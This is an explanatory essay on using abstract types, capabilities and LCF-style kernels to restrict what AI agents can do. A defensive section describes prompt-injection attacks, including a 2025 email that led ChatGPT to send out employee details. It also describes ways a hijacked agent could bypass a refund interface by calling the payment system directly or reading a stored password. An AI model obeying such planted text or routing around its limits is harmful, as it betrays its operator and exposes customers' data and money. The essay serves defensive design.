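# Abstract types as a least-privilege interface for AI agents

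## What is an abstract type, and what would it mean to give one to an AI agent?

An abstract type is a kind of data that outside code can create and use only through a fixed set of operations, without access to how the data is stored. Programming languages have offered such types since the 1970s, mainly to stop one part of a large program from damaging another part's data. Abstract types might also restrict what an AI agent can do. An agent here is a language model that acts by calling software tools or by writing code that a computer runs.

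An online shop might let an agent answer customers' emails and pay refunds, but require a person to approve any refund above 50 euros. The owner could give the agent the password to the payment database and written instructions to respect the limit. The limit would then hold only as long as the model obeyed its instructions. Alternatively, the owner could give the agent an abstract type, "refund", with two operations. One creates a refund for a given order and amount, and rejects any amount above 50 euros. The other submits a finished refund to the payment system. In principle, the agent then has no way even to create a refund of 9,000 euros. The open questions are whether this holds in practice and, if it does, how much it protects the shop.

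### Types, modules and signatures

A type is a label that a programming language attaches to a piece of data to show what kind of data it is, such as a whole number, a text, or a list of texts. The type determines which operations make sense. For example, a program can multiply two prices but not two surnames. In many languages, the compiler (the software that translates a program into a form the machine can run) checks this before the program runs and rejects code that tries to multiply surnames.

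A module is a named bundle of types and operations that belong together. In ML, a family of languages that grew out of a theorem prover at Edinburgh in the 1970s, a module can also have a signature, which is a published list of its contents with the type of each item and none of the code behind it. MacQueen, Harper and Reppy, in *The History of Standard ML* (2020), explain that signatures do for modules what types do for values, and that a programmer hides a component simply by leaving it off the list. The shop's signature might look like this:

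```
signature REFUND =
sig
  type refund
  exception Refused
  val make   : string * int -> refund
  val submit : refund -> unit
end
```

The line `type refund` announces that refunds exist and gives no hint of what they consist of. The operation `make` takes an order number (a text, or "string") and an amount in cents (an integer), and returns a refund. A listed operation that returns a new value of the abstract type is a constructor. The operation `submit` takes a refund and returns `unit`, ML's way of marking that nothing useful comes back. `Refused` is the error that `make` raises when it turns a request down. Behind the signature stands the module itself:

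```
structure Refund :> REFUND =
struct
  type refund = string * int
  exception Refused
  fun make (order, cents) =
    if cents >= 1 andalso cents <= 5000
    then (order, cents)
    else raise Refused
  fun submit (order, cents) =
    PaymentSystem.pay (order, cents)
end
```

Inside the module a refund is nothing more than a pair, an order number and a count of cents. That pair is the representation, the concrete data behind the abstract value. Someone who has read the module and knows this might try to skip the check by writing the pair out directly:

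```
Refund.submit ("A1047", 900000);
```

The compiler rejects the line because `submit` needs a `refund` and the line supplies a text and a number. A refund is in fact a text and a number, but the signature hides this from code outside the module. Outside code has to call `make` to get a `refund`, and `make ("A1047", 900000)` raises `Refused`. There is a proof that no outside program, however clever, can bypass `make`.

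This protection depends on attaching the signature with `:>`, which makes it opaque. *Abstract Types and Functors*, a chapter of Lawrence Paulson's textbook on ML, shows the difference using queues, which let items in only at the back and out only at the front. One of its modules stores a queue as an ordinary list. If the programmer attaches the signature with a plain `:`, queues and lists remain the same type, so the operation that removes the front element of a queue also works on any list of words. With `:>`, the same attempt fails with the error "Type conflict". In the shop's module, changing `:>` to `:` would therefore let the 9,000-euro line through.

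The chapter also describes a subtler leak, through ML's built-in equality test. Suppose the module stores a queue as two lists, the front part in order and the back part reversed. The queue 1, 2 then has more than one representation, since the 2 can be in either list. The equality test compares representations, so it can report that two identical queues differ, which reveals to outside code how the queues are stored. An opaque signature removes the equality test unless the programmer lists it explicitly.

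According to MacQueen and colleagues, the first ML already had a declaration, `abstype`, which paired a hidden concrete type with a set of exported functions, while opaque signatures, written with `:>`, came in with the 1997 revision of Standard ML. Paulson writes that `abstype` "looks distinctly dated" but has the advantage of hiding only the types a programmer chooses, whereas an opaque signature hides every type it leaves unspecified. This matters for something like a dictionary, whose users must be able to write down the words they look up. Similarly, refunds in the shop should be opaque, but the agent has to be able to type an order number.

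Programmers wanted abstract types to protect against mistakes more than against attackers. *Stacks and Queues*, a lecture note from Edinburgh, describes a package that stores sets of numbers as lists and relies on those lists containing no duplicates. If other code could treat any list as a set, a careless colleague could pass in a list with duplicates and get unpredictable results. "No duplicates" is an invariant, a property that every value of the type should have, and hiding the representation ensures that only the module's own code can break it. The shop's limit of 50 euros is also an invariant, but the compiler does not check the figure. If the programmer types 50000 instead of 5000, the program still compiles and the limit becomes 500 euros.

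A signature can also hide too much. MacQueen and colleagues give the example of a module for the natural numbers whose signature offers only zero and addition. Outside code can then produce only zero, because adding zero to zero gives zero. If the signature also includes an operation that adds one, outside code can produce every natural number. Whoever picks the constructors therefore decides which values outside code can ever hold, and an agent given a badly chosen list may be perfectly contained but useless.

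### Least privilege, capabilities and ambient authority

Security researchers arrived at a similar design by asking what happens when a program fails or is misused. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations of misuse, because only the few programs that held the misused privilege need an audit.

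Their example is an airline where a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for his own flights. The airline may want to withhold that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to a manager at the right level. The reservation agent doesn't need the list to do his job, and nobody in the example suspects him of wrongdoing.

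Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, applies to signatures. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer that a system list what it permits rather than what it forbids. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps for years, without anyone noticing. A signature is a list of permissions, so if the shop's programmer forgets an operation, the agent can't do part of its work, but the omission gives it no extra access.

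The same paper describes something very close to an abstract type. A "protected object" is a data structure whose existence is known but which other programs can reach only by calling the subsystem that manages it, at designated entry points. The subsystem can enforce any rule its author can program. Ordinary file permissions control only reading and writing, so they can't express the paper's examples of "only on weekdays", "only the average of these figures" and "only if two users agree", or a spending limit such as "up to 50 euros".

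How a program gets a privilege matters as well as how large the privilege is. In security, a capability is a reference that names a resource and carries permission to use it. The word does not refer here to an AI model's abilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that, when presented, proves the holder may use the object it names. Most capability systems keep these tickets separate from ordinary data, so nobody can get one by copying out or guessing a piece of text.

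The usual alternative is ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines this as authority that its user exercises without selecting it, and compares it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens when a worthy person walks up to it. Files on a Unix computer work this way. A program asks to open a file by name, without presenting credentials, and the system checks whose account the program is running under. So a photo viewer can usually open its user's tax returns too.

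Ambient authority also lets users trick a program into misusing its permissions, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. In the classic example, which Miller and colleagues retell, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file named BILL, and users could tell it where to put its output. A user who gave the name BILL got the compiler to overwrite the billing records, which the user had no right to change. The compiler had authority from both its operator and its user, and no way to indicate which authority it was acting on. If users had been required to supply a capability for the output file and not just a name, the trick would have failed, because the user had no capability for BILL.

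### How an agent acts, and how outsiders steer it

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software turns some of that text into action. In the simplest arrangement, the tool call, the model writes a short structured message naming a tool and its inputs, and the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. A refund takes one call to `make` and one to `submit`. In the other arrangement, the model writes a small program that uses several tools, for example to find every order that a courier lost on Tuesday and refund each one. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, regard this second approach as promising because it uses less text and makes tool use more explicit and easier to audit. A compiler can also check the program before it runs. It has nothing to check in a bare tool call, so the software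 that receives the call has to do the checking.

The agent in the shop is a deputy, like the compiler in the story, but it is easier to confuse. It acts for the owner but spends its day reading messages from strangers. Prompt injection is the practice of planting text in the material an agent reads so that the agent follows someone else's instructions. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) says this works because a model receives a single sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and nothing in the sequence marks which parts are the developer's instructions and which are data.

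The attacks have become subtler than "ignore your instructions". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a dull follow-up about a company restructuring, but partway down it says that the reader's assistant is fully authorized to retrieve an employee's details and should submit them to an outside "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails. Filters that classify inputs as malicious or ordinary usually miss such messages, because catching them requires detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

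Better training helps, and OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack. Fortune (2025) quoted Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, who expected prompt injection to remain a long-term problem and wanted much clearer boundaries around what such systems may do.

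OpenAI similarly advises designing the system so that manipulation does limited harm even when it succeeds. Its example is a customer-support worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. Customers will lie to or threaten this worker, and some of the lies will work, so the company caps refunds with fixed software that doesn't depend on the worker's judgement. An abstract type is one way to build such a cap, with a compiler enforcing the boundary. Odersky and colleagues start from the more pessimistic assumption that the model may be cooperating fully with an attacker, and ask what it could still do.

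### What could go wrong at the shop

Suppose someone emails the shop's agent and persuades it to send 9,000 euros to a stranger. If the agent has the database password, it can write any amount to any account, alter old records, or read other customers' details. This authority is ambient because the database checks only who has logged in. And because the password is text, the sender might ask for that instead. An administrator could restrict the agent's database account to running one stored procedure that checks the amount. That would be a good idea, and the restricted account would effectively be an abstract type.

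If the agent has only the refund type, three separate things decide whether the money is safe.

To forge a refund, the agent would need a value of type `refund` that never passed through `make`. ML's type rules forbid this, but many languages let programs override their type rules, for example with a cast that makes the compiler treat a plain pair as a refund. The guarantee also depends on trusted code, which must be correct for the rest to be safe. In their own system, Odersky and colleagues trust the compiler, the library of permitted operations and the runtime (the software that executes the checked program), but not the model or anything it writes.

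The agent can bypass the interface if it has another way to reach the systems behind it. The module pays out money by calling `PaymentSystem.pay`. If the agent's code can name that operation too, it can write `PaymentSystem.pay ("A1047", 900000)`, and the compiler will accept it. The refund type is still sound, since the agent hasn't forged a refund, but the agent can pay out money without one. An agent that can open the file where the shop keeps its database password can also bypass the interface. Preventing this requires a language in which code can affect the world only through capabilities that someone has given it, and ordinary ML is not such a language.

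The interface itself may permit too much. On a mailing list about capability security, Alan Karp (2026) distinguishes permission, which covers what an actor may do, such as call a service, from authority, which covers the effects that follow, such as the change the service then makes to a database. The shop's signature is a short list of the agent's permissions, but they give the agent authority to move the shop's money to customers in portions of up to 50 euros, and nothing in the signature limits how many portions. A refund of 49 euros to someone who doesn't deserve one causes no type error. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people who look only at a mechanism, especially one that no attack can logically beat, may come to trust the rest of the system more than it deserves.

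## Why can outside code build only what the constructors allow?

The argument that outside code can get a refund only through `make` is older than Standard ML. Morris (1973), in *Protection in Programming Languages*, wanted programmers to be able to prove that a piece of code works by reading only that piece, whatever code other people later put around it. Morris advised treating any undebugged program as the work of "a malicious enemy", even when one person wrote all the code. Such a proof has to hold for every possible outside program, so it also covers one written by a language model that an attacker has hijacked.

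### Alteration, discovery and impersonation

Morris's example is a module that stores each interval as a pair of numbers, its lower and upper ends. A user who knows this can misuse an interval in three ways. Alteration means changing its contents without using the module's operations. Discovery means looking inside, for instance by picking out the first number of the pair. Impersonation means giving the module an ordinary pair, which it did not make, to use as an interval. The line submitting 9,000 euros as a bare text and number was an attempt at impersonation.

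Alteration and impersonation hurt the module's author, whose code may then crash or never finish. The author could check every input, but some checks take as much work as the operation itself. Suppose a module stores sets as sorted lists so that it can find an item by binary search, which halves the range at every step. Checking that a list is sorted means looking at every element, and by then the module could have found the item. Discovery does the author no direct harm. Morris also conceded that users sometimes have decent reasons to break the rules, such as making their code faster or using the interval module's addition on complex numbers, which are also pairs.

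### Seals and trademarks

Morris proposed a function, `Createseal`, that returns a new matched pair of functions, `Seal` and `Unseal`, each time a program calls it. `Seal` turns any object into a sealed one. The matching `Unseal` returns the original object, and every other operation on the sealed one fails. The interval module keeps both functions private, seals each interval before handing it out, and unseals each one that comes back. If outside code builds its own pair of numbers and passes it to the module as an interval, `Unseal` rejects it because its own `Seal` did not produce it.

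Morris noticed that a seal gives two kinds of protection that a programmer can use separately. Authentication guarantees that the module sealed the object. Limited access prevents all other code from examining the object. If the module publishes `Unseal`, any code can examine the object, but authentication still holds.

A trademark does this more conveniently. A marked object behaves exactly like the original but carries a mark that anyone can check and only the module can apply. Morris compared it to the mark that Underwriters' Laboratories, a product tester, puts on an appliance. Buyers can open the appliance, and they trust the mark because of who put it there. Private types in OCaml, a member of the ML family, are a close counterpart. According to the *Language extensions* chapter of OCaml's manual, outside code can read the parts of such a value but can't construct one directly or assign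 to its changeable fields. A private type would be enough for the shop, whose owner doesn't mind if the agent reads the amount of a refund.

If the module publishes `Seal` and keeps `Unseal` private, the protection is reversed. Anyone can seal an object and leave it in a public place, and only the holder of `Unseal` can read it. But the holder can't assume anything about the contents, since anyone may have sealed them. Such an interface would hide data from an agent but wouldn't limit what the agent could build.

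Morris showed how to make seals out of trademarks by wrapping an object in a marked function that returns the object only when given a secret password. Making trademarks out of access control alone worked poorly, because the program had to search a list of all marked objects every time it used one. He took this difficulty as a sign that authentication and limited access are separate ideas, but admitted that this belief rested partly on intuition.

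Seals work while the program runs, and Morris expected them to be inefficient on the machines of the time. ML's compiler gets the same effect by checking types at compile time. *Signed and Sealed* proves that two styles of defining an abstract type, tagging values explicitly and hiding them behind a signature, can each be converted into the other.

### The inductive rule

In ML, Morris's interval module looks like this:

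```
signature INTERVAL =
sig
  type interval
  val create : int * int -> interval
  val min    : interval -> int
  val max    : interval -> int
  val sum    : interval * interval -> interval
end

structure Interval :> INTERVAL =
struct
  type interval = int * int
  fun create (x, y) = if x <= y then (x, y) else (y, x)
  fun min (lo, hi) = lo
  fun max (lo, hi) = hi
  fun sum ((a, b), (c, d)) = (a + c, b + d)
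end
```

The invariant, P, is that an interval's lower end never exceeds its upper end. Morris's inductive rule is that every value the module seals has P if each one has P whenever all the values sealed before it do. This isn't circular, because the module can unseal only what went through `Seal` earlier, so the first interval in any run can't depend on another interval.

Only two operations return an interval, so the proof has two cases.

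- `create` receives two numbers x and y. If x ≤ y it returns (x, y), which has P. Otherwise y < x and it returns (y, x), which also has P.
- `sum` receives two intervals (a, b) and (c, d), which the module made earlier. By assumption a ≤ b and c ≤ d. Adding the two inequalities gives a + c ≤ b + d, so the result has P.

The operations `min` and `max` need no check because they return plain numbers. The proof doesn't involve the outside program, so it holds whether that program is ten lines or ten million lines long.

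A slightly different version of the argument shows exactly which intervals outside code can get. They form the reachable set, R, which is the smallest set that contains everything `create` can return and is closed under `sum`, meaning that the sum of any two members is also a member. R contains only the intervals added in an endless series of rounds. The first round adds all the results of `create`, and each later round adds every sum of two intervals already in the set.

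Every interval that an outside program holds is in R, by induction on the order in which the program obtains them. The type rules let the program obtain an interval only from `create` or `sum`. An interval from `create` is in R by definition. An interval from `sum` is the sum of two intervals that the program already held. Those two are in R by the induction hypothesis, so their sum is too.

The set of all pairs that satisfy P contains every result of `create` and is closed under `sum`. R is the smallest such set, so every pair in R satisfies P. An invariant therefore holds for every reachable pair, but it may also hold for pairs that outside code cannot reach. If the module offered a single fixed interval, (0, 1), in place of `create`, outside code could reach only (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3) and so on. These pairs all satisfy P, but they also all have a lower end of 0, which P does not require.

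The induction is shorter for the shop's refunds, because `make` is the only constructor and takes no earlier refund as input. The reachable set consists of every pair of a text and an amount from 1 to 5000 cents. It includes a refund of 49 euros for an order number that doesn't exist, since `make` never looks the order up. Theorem provers in the ML tradition use the same induction with "has a proof" as the property P.

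### How machine integers break the proof

The step from a ≤ b and c ≤ d to a + c ≤ b + d is correct for mathematical integers, but computers usually store an integer in a fixed number of bits. *Module Stdlib.Int*, in OCaml's standard library documentation, specifies that arithmetic wraps around at the limit instead of failing. On an ordinary 64-bit machine, OCaml's integers have 63 bits, and the largest, `max_int`, is 4,611,686,018,427,387,903. Adding 1 to it gives the smallest, `min_int`, −4,611,686,018,427,387,904.

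With the interval module rewritten in OCaml, an outside program can write:

```
let bad = Interval.sum (Interval.create (0, 1),
                        Interval.create (0, max_int))
```

Both inputs have P. The lower end of the result is 0 + 0 = 0, and the upper end is 1 + `max_int`, which wraps round to `min_int`. The resulting interval starts at 0 and ends more than four quintillion below it. No code forged a value, and the program type-checks. The type rules still confine outside code to the reachable set, but that set contains a value that the proof had ruled out.

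The original ML version avoids this failure because, in Standard ML's *INTEGER signature*, most operations on fixed-size integers raise an `Overflow` error when the result doesn't fit. The same call to `sum` then returns no interval, so P remains true of every interval that exists.

How easily outside code can reach the bad value depends on the constructors. *Abstraction and parametricity*, a chapter of Cambridge course notes, proves that every value is zero or more in a module with two constructors, `zero` and `succ`, which adds one. A footnote adds that the proof ignores overflow. An OCaml program could therefore break this invariant too, but only by calling `succ` 2⁶² times, which would take about 146 years at a billion calls a second. On an older machine with 31-bit integers, it would take about a second. In the interval module, one call to `sum` is enough, because `create` accepts `max_int`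 directly.

A programmer could restore the invariant by passing the result of `sum` through `create`, which puts the two ends in order, but the result could still be wrong. In the example, the sum of (0, 1) and (0, `max_int`) becomes the interval from `min_int` to 0, which has P but is not the correct sum. An abstract type protects only the property its author chose and proved, and here the author needed a stronger one.

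### Abstract types as existential types

Morris argued in prose about a language without declared types. Mitchell and Plotkin (1988), in *Abstract Types Have Existential Type*, expressed the hiding as part of a type system. They gave a type to a whole implementation, that is, to a hidden representation together with its operations. For intervals the type is:

```
∃t. (int × int → t) × (t → int) × (t → int) × (t × t → t)
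```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", an arrow leads from a function's input to its output, and × joins items. The formula means that there exists a type t with a function from two integers to t, two functions from t to an integer, and a function from two t's to one t. It is the signature `INTERVAL` written on one line. To make a value of this type, the programmer packs a concrete type, here int × int, with four functions whose types match the signature with int × int in place of t. The package's type still has t in place of int × int.

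Mitchell and Plotkin then set out rules for code that opens such a package. The package must supply an implementation of every declared operation, with a matching type. Inside the code that opens it, only the declared operations may have a type that contains t. So if someone has already written a function for a different type also named `stack`, the compiler won't let that code apply it to the new stacks. Finally, the type of the code's result may not contain t, so no value of the hidden type leaves that code.

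Mitchell and Plotkin defended this last rule with a program that chooses its implementation as it runs, for example using one way of storing matrices that are mostly zeros and another for full ones. The choice isn't made until after compilation, so the compiler can't allow later code to depend on it. They also reported an objection from David MacQueen, a designer of Standard ML's modules, that the rule is too strict when one module needs to build on another's type.

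### Two implementations that no outside program can tell apart

The typing rules restrict what outside code can write. John Reynolds worked on a stronger claim, about what outside code can find out. In *Towards a Theory of Type Structure* (1974), he started from the belief that a program's meaning should never depend on how a language represents its primitive types, and noted that Morris held a similar view. He opened a 1983 paper with a story that Zeilberger (2013) reproduced in *A fable* after Reynolds's death. At a university that dismisses professors for making a false statement in class, two of them teach complex numbers. Descartes defines a complex number by two coordinates, and Bessel by a length and an angle. After the first lecture, the registrar accidentally swaps their classes. Neither ever says anything false to the other's students, because after giving their definitions, both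 talk only about operations such as addition and multiplication.

Reynolds's abstraction theorem is the mathematical form of this. Wadler's *Theorems for Free!* (1989) condenses it to "terms evaluated in related environments yield related values". An environment here is the set of values and operations available to a program. Comparing two implementations requires a relation that pairs each value in the first with the values in the second that represent the same thing. If all the operations respect the relation, every outside program does too.

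Schaefer, He and New (2026), in *Logical Relations on Display*, work through a very small case. An abstract type X has a starting value `init`, an operation `flip` from X to X, and an observer `read` that answers yes or no. One implementation stores X as a truth value. It starts at true, `flip` negates it, and `read` returns it. The other stores X as a whole number, which starts at 0. There `flip` adds one and `read` tests whether the number is even. Let R(b, n) hold when the truth value b and the number n give the same answer to `read`, so that true goes with the even numbers and false with the odd ones. There are three conditions to check:

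```
R(init₁, init₂)
R(b, n)  implies  R(flip₁ b, flip₂ n)
R(b, n)  implies  read₁ b = read₂ n
```

All three conditions are true. The starting values match because 0 is even. `flip` negates b and adds one to n, which changes both answers, so matching values still match. The condition on `read` is the definition of R.

Schaefer and colleagues then extend R from X to every type in their language. On types that don't involve X, being related means being equal. Two functions are related if they turn related inputs into related outputs. By induction on the structure of programs, every program sends related inputs to related outputs. So if neither a program's input nor its result involves X, the program gives the same result with both implementations. A proof assistant, Cubical Agda, has checked the whole argument. One consequence is that a program that receives an X from elsewhere can never compute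 how many times someone has flipped it, even if the implementation stores that number.

The general recipe, as *Abstraction and parametricity* gives it, reads the conditions straight off the signature. Wherever the abstract type t appears, put R. For an ordinary type such as int, put equality, and for an arrow put "implies". If T is the type of the operations, and u and v are implementations with representations A and B, then:

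```
if T[R](u, v) holds for some relation R between A and B,
then  pack A, u  =  pack B, v   as values of type ∃t.T
```

The equals sign means that the two packages behave alike in every program that uses them. Computer scientists call this representation independence. Mitchell's *Representation Independence and Data Abstraction* (1986) describes it as one purpose of type checking, which lets programs depend on how a stack behaves and not on how the module stores it. *Logical Relations as Types* (2020) proves representation independence for two implementations of queues as ML-style modules, so a test on a queue gives the same result with either.

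Morris's rule is a special case of the theorem. To derive it, we compare an implementation with itself and let R(x, y) mean that x equals y and has property P. The conditions on the operations then require every constructor to preserve P. The course notes derive invariants this way, and their version also covers a case that the "first bad moment" argument above left out, in which a module's operation takes a function from outside code and calls it on an interval. This gives outside code an interval even though the operation doesn't return one. The rule for arrows covers intervals passed this way, so the module's author has to check that they have P too.

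### The premises

The guarantee depends on sound typing, which means that if a program passes the type checker, no value in it will be treated at run time as having a type it doesn't have. Soundness needs a mathematical proof for each language. Mitchell and Plotkin believed that their language was secure in this sense but acknowledged that they couldn't show it rigorously, because they had no precise definition of security. A footnote cited later work that had made some progress. Even if researchers have proved a language sound, its compiler may have bugs.

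The language must also give outside code no way to bypass the type system. The "first bad moment" argument relies on every interval coming from `create` or `sum`. An unchecked cast from a pair to an interval would act as an extra constructor that accepts any pair, so the reachable set would include every pair.

The operations must also be correct, and changeable memory adds a danger beyond overflow. Suppose the shop's `make` took the amount in a memory cell belonging to the caller and stored the cell itself in the refund. An agent could put 4900 cents in the cell, call `make`, pass the check, and then change the cell to 900000. The refund would have come from `make` and been within the limit when checked, but it would now exceed that limit. Morris prevented this by requiring such cells to be local, meaning that no expression outside the module has one as its value. A cell can escape when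 the module passes it to an outside procedure, returns it to a caller, or stores it where outside code can read it. His table module creates its own cells and lets none escape, so he could prove that its entries stay in ascending order from one call to the next.

Representation independence is also harder to establish when programs can change memory, which they cannot do in the language of Schaefer and colleagues' small example. *Two for the Price of One* (2012) studies modules that use changeable memory. It finds that outside programs are unable to distinguish related implementations only if those programs meet an extra condition, stated in terms of the programs' correctness proofs.

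### What lies outside the theorem

The theorem covers the results a program computes but not how long it takes. The Cambridge notes describe the same set stored as a list and as an ordered tree. Searching a long list usually takes longer than searching the tree, so a program with a clock might tell the two apart even though every answer is identical.

The theorem also doesn't restrict what else the program does, such as calling `PaymentSystem.pay` directly. The inductive rule proves properties of individual values, so it establishes that every refund is at most 50 euros, but it can't establish a limit of 500 euros a day, which is a property of a collection of payments. A program can call `make` a thousand times and submit each refund, or call it once and pass the same refund to `submit` a thousand times. At 50 euros each, the shop pays out 50,000 euros either way.

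## How well has the method held in theorem provers?

Theorem provers, programs that help people write mathematical proofs and check every step, are the oldest and strictest test of abstract types. The test is strict because a single forged value can be a false theorem, from which a user can prove any statement. Robin Milner built a theorem prover at Stanford in 1972 and named it LCF after the logic it used, the Logic of Computable Functions. A user stated a goal and split it into smaller goals with commands such as induction, until the system could solve each one directly.

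Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* describes two problems with Stanford LCF. The system stored every proof in full, so memory limited how long a proof could be. The Stanford computer had only about one megabyte, according to Gordon's *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (2015). Users also couldn't easily add to the system's fixed set of commands. Solving both problems at once looks dangerous, because if users write their own proof commands and the system throws the proofs away, nobody can check afterwards whether a command's proof was valid.

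Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and solved this with an abstract type of theorems, `thm`. Its predefined values are axioms, and its operations are the logic's inference rules, each of which takes existing theorems and returns a new one. The system performs each step of a proof and then discards it, which Gordon compares to a lecturer rubbing out earlier parts of a proof on a small blackboard. Milner's team designed ML as the language for writing proof commands and gave it strict type checking to protect `thm`. They wrote in the preface to their 1979 book that "only inferences can compute such values" (quoted in Paulson, 2012, *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*).

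### A kernel with two rules

The code that defines `thm` and its rules is the kernel. Here is a toy kernel for a logic that has only "if … then":

```
signature KERNEL =
sig
  datatype form = Atom of string | Imp of form * form
  type thm
  exception Rule
  val assume : form -> thm
  val mp     : thm * thm -> thm
  val dest   : thm -> form list * form
end

structure Kernel :> KERNEL =
struct
  datatype form = Atom of string | Imp of form * form
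  type thm = form list * form
  exception Rule
  fun assume p = ([p], p)
  fun mp ((hs, Imp (p, q)), (gs, r)) =
        if p = r then (hs @ gs, q) else raise Rule
    | mp _ = raise Rule
  fun dest th = th
end
```

A formula is either a basic statement (`Atom`) or an implication, where `Imp (p, q)` means "if p then q". A theorem has a conclusion and a list of assumptions. Logicians write p, q ⊢ r to mean that r follows from p and q. The rule `assume` turns any formula p into the theorem p ⊢ p. The rule `mp`, short for modus ponens, takes one theorem that concludes "if p then q" and another that concludes p, and returns a theorem that concludes q and has the assumptions of both. The observer `dest` lets outside code read a theorem.

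Morris's induction shows that every `thm` is a real theorem. A formula always follows from itself, so `assume` is safe. When "if p then q" follows from some assumptions and p follows from others, q follows from all of them together, so `mp` is safe too.

Suppose a user wants to prove that a football match is off, given that it is raining, that rain makes the pitch wet, and that a wet pitch means no match. The user turns these three formulas into theorems with `assume`, puts them in a list, and runs this search:

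```
fun search goal thms 0 = Kernel.assume goal
  | search goal thms n =
      let
        val a = pick thms
        val b = pick thms
        val c = Kernel.mp (a, b) handle Kernel.Rule => a
      in
        if #2 (Kernel.dest c) = goal then c
        else search goal (c :: thms) (n - 1)
      end
```

Here `pick` chooses a random item from a list. The search applies `mp` to random pairs, most of which don't fit together, and ignores the errors. With luck it finds the two steps that lead to "the match is off". After n failures it assumes the goal, which gives the theorem "the match is off ⊢ the match is off". This theorem is true but useless, and it could fool someone who reads only the conclusion. To return "the match is off" with no assumptions, the search would have to write out the pair `([], Atom "off")`, and the compiler won't accept that pair as a `thm`. The argument would be the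 same if an AI system or an attacker had written `search`.

Practical search procedures usually work backwards from the goal, and Milner called these tactics. A tactic breaks a goal into subgoals and returns a function, called the validation, that turns theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the goal. Goals and theorems are both represented as a list of assumptions with a conclusion, but anyone can write down a goal. Milner stressed that users could write tactics "even invalid ones – with great freedom" and still never produce a non-theorem. Paulson notes that a bad tactic does waste its user's time, because proving the subgoals then fails to prove the original goal.

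### What the method costs and what it has carried

An LCF-style prover discards its proofs, so a sceptic has nothing to inspect and must trust the kernel. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, contrasts this with provers that store each proof in full, so a sceptic can check it with their own program. The difference is smaller than it looks, because programmers can easily modify an LCF-style kernel to write out each step for a separate checker, as Harrison points out in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*.

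Programmers also have to build every clever algorithm out of the kernel's rules, which is usually harder than writing it directly and sometimes makes it perform poorly. Gordon gives the example of a tactic that researchers built to reproduce the search methods of an older family of provers. It couldn't match the speed or generality of ACL2, the current member of that family. Researchers had argued for at least twenty years about whether the extra assurance justified these drawbacks, and in Gordon's view they hadn't settled the question by 2015, although many proof assistants, perhaps most, were built on descendants of Milner's design.

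The Flyspeck project gives an idea of how much untrusted code a small kernel can support. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. After five years the referees said they were only "99% certain" of it. Hales then set out to check it by computer, mostly in HOL Light, a small LCF-style prover. Adams's *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* describes how Hales divided the main text into about 700 lemmas, offered a cash bounty for each and considered work from anyone. Contributors could submit any ML code that added no axioms and stored the agreed theorem under the agreed name. The formalised main text ran to about 450,000 lines and 1.3 billion basic inferences. Harrison puts the kernel that performs such inferences at about 400 lines.

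But a `thm` exists only inside one running program. Proving Flyspeck's 23,000 non-linear inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processing in roughly 600 separate sessions, so the main session couldn't receive those theorems as values of type `thm`. A special routine checked that the sessions had used compatible definitions, and the project then effectively assumed the results as an axiom.

### Unsound rules

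Adams also wrote HOL Zero, a basic prover designed to be as trustworthy as possible. In 2012, Schmalz started a discussion on the mailing list of Isabelle, another LCF-style prover. Adams replied there by sorting the weaknesses of LCF-style provers into three groups: mistakes in the kernel's logic, gaps in the protection around the kernel, and displays that mislead users about what they have proved.

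The best-known kernel mistake is in HOL, a prover for higher-order logic that Gordon developed from LCF in the 1980s. A HOL user can introduce a new constant c with a definition c = t, where t is an existing term. The kernel then returns the theorem ⊢ c = t, so the definition rule is a constructor of theorems. HOL users rely heavily on this rule because they prefer defining numbers and lists to adding axioms about them.

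The fault involved type variables. In HOL a term can contain a type variable, α, that stands for any type, and a user can replace α throughout a theorem with a particular type. Let t be the formula "any two values of type α are equal". This is true if α is a type with only one value, and false if α is the type of truth values, which has two. Since t is a formula, its type is "truth value", and the constant c defined by ⊢ c = t has the same type. Replacing α in ⊢ c = t with a one-value type proves that c is true, and replacing it with the type of truth values proves that c is false. Because the type of c doesn't contain α, c is the same constant in both theorems, and together they prove that true equals false.

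Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that the early definition rules were incorrect, though Gordon writes that they had seemed "obviously correct". The repair added a side condition that every type variable in t must also appear in the type of c. With support from the Australian body DSTO, the project then commissioned Andrew Pitts to validate the definition rules, and he produced informal proofs that they could not introduce a contradiction. ML's type checker had worked correctly throughout, but one constructor allowed a falsehood, as `sum` did when integers wrapped around.

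Substitution has caused more trouble. For every number x, the statement "some y differs from x" is true. If a faulty rule replaces x with y, the result is "some y differs from y", which is false. A correct rule first renames the original y, giving "some z differs from y". Adams wrote that most HOL systems, perhaps all, had got such operations wrong at some stage. Harrison reports that almost all implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives involved renaming variables. He also recalls at least one announced solution to an open problem that turned out to come from a bug in the prover.

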